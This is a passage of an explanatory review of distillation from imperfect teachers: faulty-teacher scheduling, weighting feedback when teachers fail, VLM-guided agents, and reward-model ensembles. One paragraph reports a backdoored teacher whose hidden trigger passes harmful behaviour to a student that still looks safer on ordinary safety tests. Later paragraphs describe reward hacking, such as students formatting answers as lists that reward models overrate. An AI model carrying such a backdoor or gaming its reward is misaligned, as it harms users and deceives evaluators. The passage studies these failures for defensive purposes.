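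These weights measure how strongly training changed a teacher's preferences, not whether it improved them. The formula sums the squared changes, so harmful changes count as much as helpful ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the distance reflects how much the choice of token affects the teacher's own reward. If that reward was wrong, the teacher would get the most weight where the choice of token most affected the faulty reward. Dividing by the teacher's average distance does not prevent this when the error appears only on certain prompts. All three teachers in the experiments were competent, and none fell more than 1.3 points below the original model outside its own specialty.

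### Deliberately faulty teachers

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a faulty teacher in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. Their method keeps routing fixed but adjusts how many prompts each domain receives. A simple rule for protecting weak domains multiplies each domain's share by exp(η · loss) at every step. The loss is the student's divergence from the teacher, relative to its level early in training. This is Hedge with the sign reversed, so the domain with the largest loss gains share.

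The simple rule overreacted to noise. In one run, the domain that looked worst changed 52 times in 145 steps. A brief jump in the divergence from the programming teacher raised programming's share from 0.30 to 0.56, and the share stayed there after programming was no longer the worst domain. Chen and colleagues' version limits each measurement to a range around its recent median, recalculates the shares at each update instead of accumulating them, and measures how far each domain has fallen from its own best level.

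The test was one run of 60 steps, with random noise averaging zero added to the programming teacher's signal. The shares remained stable and the other domains kept improving, but the scheduler did not reduce the faulty teacher's share. This kind of noise is also the mildest error a teacher can have, because it doesn't push the student in any particular direction.

Students do learn a teacher's systematic errors. A small experiment in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a tiny teacher on text in which every "the" had been changed to "tha". Students of this teacher picked up the misspelling more than students in control groups did.

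*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which an attacker had trained the teacher to behave harmfully whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger. The attacker also put the trigger in some of the training prompts. A clean student learned the harmful behaviour but also became better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. Limiting the size of the per-token rewards delayed the transfer in some settings but did not reliably prevent it. Routing by domain does not protect against this, because the compromised teacher is the assigned one.

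### How much weight to give advice when the teacher failed

A teacher that gets a problem wrong may still give useful feedback on most of the tokens in the student's answer. Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, studied how much weight to give this feedback. They used an offline version of distillation, in which the student writes its answers once, the teacher scores them once, and training reuses these records. This takes less compute, but it repeatedly trains the student on the same teacher errors.

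In their main mathematics experiment, the teacher failed on 4,830 of 17,398 problems. Their method sets the weights for these problems as follows:

1. It trains a copy of the student only on problems the teacher solved.
2. For each answer to a problem the teacher failed, it measures how much this training raised or lowered the probability of each token.
3. It gives the answer a weight of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. The weight is higher if the training favoured the answer's tokens strongly and evenly.
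4. It trains the original student on all the problems, with a weight of 1 for those the teacher solved.

They call the quantity in step 2 learnability. It shows whether an answer resembles what the student learns from successful cases, but not whether the teacher's advice on that answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics contests.

| Weight on problems the teacher failed | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
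|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55.0 | 66.4 | 58.0 | 40.5 |
| Zero | 55.5 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 39.7 |
| Same reduced weight for all (0.25) | 56.4 | 68.7 | 59.3 | 41.1 |
| Based on learnability | 57.1 | 69.1 | 60.0 | 42.1 |

Ai and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across training runs, so the size of chance differences has to be estimated from other information. Each average covers 2,880 answers, because the student answered each of the 30 problems in three contests 32 times. Random variation in those answers alone gives the difference between two averages a standard error of up to 1.3 points. Training adds more variation. Sun and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with different seeds and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.5 points on a similar mathematics score.

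The gap of 0.5 between full and zero weight is therefore uninformative, and so is the gap of 0.7 between the last two rows, which amounts to less than one problem in 90. The gap of 2.1 between the first and last rows is suggestive, but one pair of training runs isn't enough to confirm it. Further runs with shared weights of 0.15 and 0.5 averaged 56.6 and 56.3, which supports using some reduced weight. They don't show that learnability improves on a shared weight, because the average dropped to 56.9 in one case and 56.4 in the other when Ai and colleagues moved the boundaries between the three groups of answers.

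The full method also beat full weighting on all five benchmarks with both sizes of student, which is unlikely to be chance alone. Two of these benchmarks tested programming. The training data for programming had no tests to run, so Ai and colleagues counted the teacher as successful if it produced one complete, valid program in the right format, even if the program did the wrong thing. The improvement in programming therefore can't show that the method recognizes a teacher's wrong solutions.

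### Asking a vision-language model for help

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can suggest an action from an image of a game or a room. Consulting one at every step is slow and expensive, and it may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model as a temporary teacher for a small agent that later acts alone.

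The agent asks the teacher for advice when its own policy is uncertain. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of its action probabilities divided by the highest possible entropy, which gives a value between 0 and 1. For example, the value is 1 for four equally likely actions and 0.12 for probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. When the value is above a fixed threshold, the agent asks the teacher and carries out the suggested action. In the six main tasks, it asked on between 1.2% and 13.3% of training steps.

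The agent learns from its own actions by standard reinforcement learning and learns to copy the teacher's. Each suggestion has a weight in the copying step of

exp(A / τ), with an upper limit of 20,

where A is the estimated advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the agent's critic expected, and τ sets how strongly this matters. With τ = 1, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of 2.7 and an advantage of −1 gives 0.37. The weight never reaches zero, so the agent still copies bad advice, only less strongly, and it can't learn to do the opposite of what a misleading teacher suggests.

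Bonetta and colleagues call the weighting an optional refinement and write that it is not a "guaranteed filter" of the teacher's errors, because the critic learns from the task's rewards. These tasks give a reward only for success, so until the agent first succeeds, the critic can't distinguish good suggestions from bad ones and the agent copies both about equally. Copying a mistake can also make the agent more certain of it, and therefore less likely to query the teacher in similar states.

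The experiments support this caution. Across the six main tasks, agents with and without the weighting differed by no more than the variation between runs. Each setting had only three runs, and the scores are the best that each run reached in training, which overstates every method's performance. The table shows average scores for three of the tasks with Qwen3.5-27B as the teacher.

| Task | Agent without a teacher | Teacher acting alone | Agent trained with the teacher |
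|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cards (CardMaze) | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Fetching an object (Fetch) | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 |
| Crossing a gap in lava (LavaGap) | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 |

In CardMaze, the agent had to make five correct choices in a row to earn any reward. The teacher never managed this, but enough of its suggestions were right for the agent to find the reward and learn the task. In Fetch, the agent did better than an agent without a teacher but worse than its own teacher, so it failed test 3. In LavaGap, it did worse than an agent without a teacher, so it failed test 2. Its LavaGap score fell to zero when the suggestions were random or came from another vision-language model, Gemma 3.

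In LavaGap, agents that carried out the teacher's suggestions without being trained to copy them also scored zero, even when the teacher was a perfect rule-based program. Copying the teacher's mistakes therefore doesn't fully explain the result. A likely reason for the zero scores is a version of the blind spot described for IBRL. Wherever the agent is undecided, the teacher acts in its place, so the agent gets no experience of its own actions there and may remain undecided.

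A teacher's own skill was also a poor predictor of how well its student would perform. In an arithmetic card game, Gemma 3 scored −3.4 when playing alone and Qwen3.5 scored 0.2. Yet the agent that learned from Gemma 3 reached the maximum score of 10, while the one that learned from Qwen3.5 stayed at 0.

### Combining reward models

Developers also train language models with reward models, networks that learn from human preferences to score whole answers. A student trained hard against one reward model tends to find answers that the model scores too highly, a problem known as reward hacking. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained with different random seeds or data. Each member serves as an expert whose advice is its score, and the developer has to decide how to combine the scores.

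The mean weights every member equally, while the minimum uses only the lowest score. A variance-penalized score subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, much like a lower confidence bound. The following invented scores from three reward models show how the rules differ.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
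| Bad, but two members overrate it | 10, 8, 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Bad, but all three overrate it | 9, 9, 8 | 8.7 | 8 | 8.6 |

The mean ranks both bad answers above the sound one. The other two rules reject the answer on which the members disagree, but every rule ranks the third answer highest because its fault does not show in the scores.

In early experiments for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences of which a quarter were wrong, and used a larger reward model to stand in for true human judgement. When they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest combined score, taking the minimum of the small models' scores or penalizing variance among them almost eliminated the harm from optimizing too hard. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced the harm, and adding a small penalty for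 departing from the original language model prevented it.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not remove it, because the members share errors. For example, the models being trained learned to write their answers as lists, which every member overrated. Ensembles did better when their members had separate pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text) than when they differed only in the final stage. Even then, the members had all learned from the same preference data and picked up the same quirks from it.

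A formula shows how much shared errors cost. If each of *K* members has an error with variance s², and any two members' errors have a correlation of *c*, the error of their mean has variance

s² · (c + (1 − c)/K).

With five members and independent errors, the typical error falls by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls by 23%, and even an unlimited number of members would reduce it by only 29%. The variance penalty doesn't solve this, because the members' disagreement reflects only the part of the error they don't share. Their agreement then looks like stronger evidence than it is, as in the earlier calculation with trainers who learned from one manual.

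Later measurements suggest that language models share many errors, even when different companies train them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. An ensemble of the best available models may therefore be less varied than it appears.

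The figures from He and colleagues allow a similar check on teachers with a common origin. The assigned teacher was wrong on 47.1% of the questions, and all three teachers were wrong together on 34.3%. If the other two had guessed among four options, independently of the first, all three would have been wrong on about 26%. The actual rate was higher, which fits He and colleagues' remark that teachers from a shared source repeat the same errors. No weighting of the three could have produced a reliable teacher for the questions they all got wrong, but comparing their answers with the known ones did show that all three had failed.
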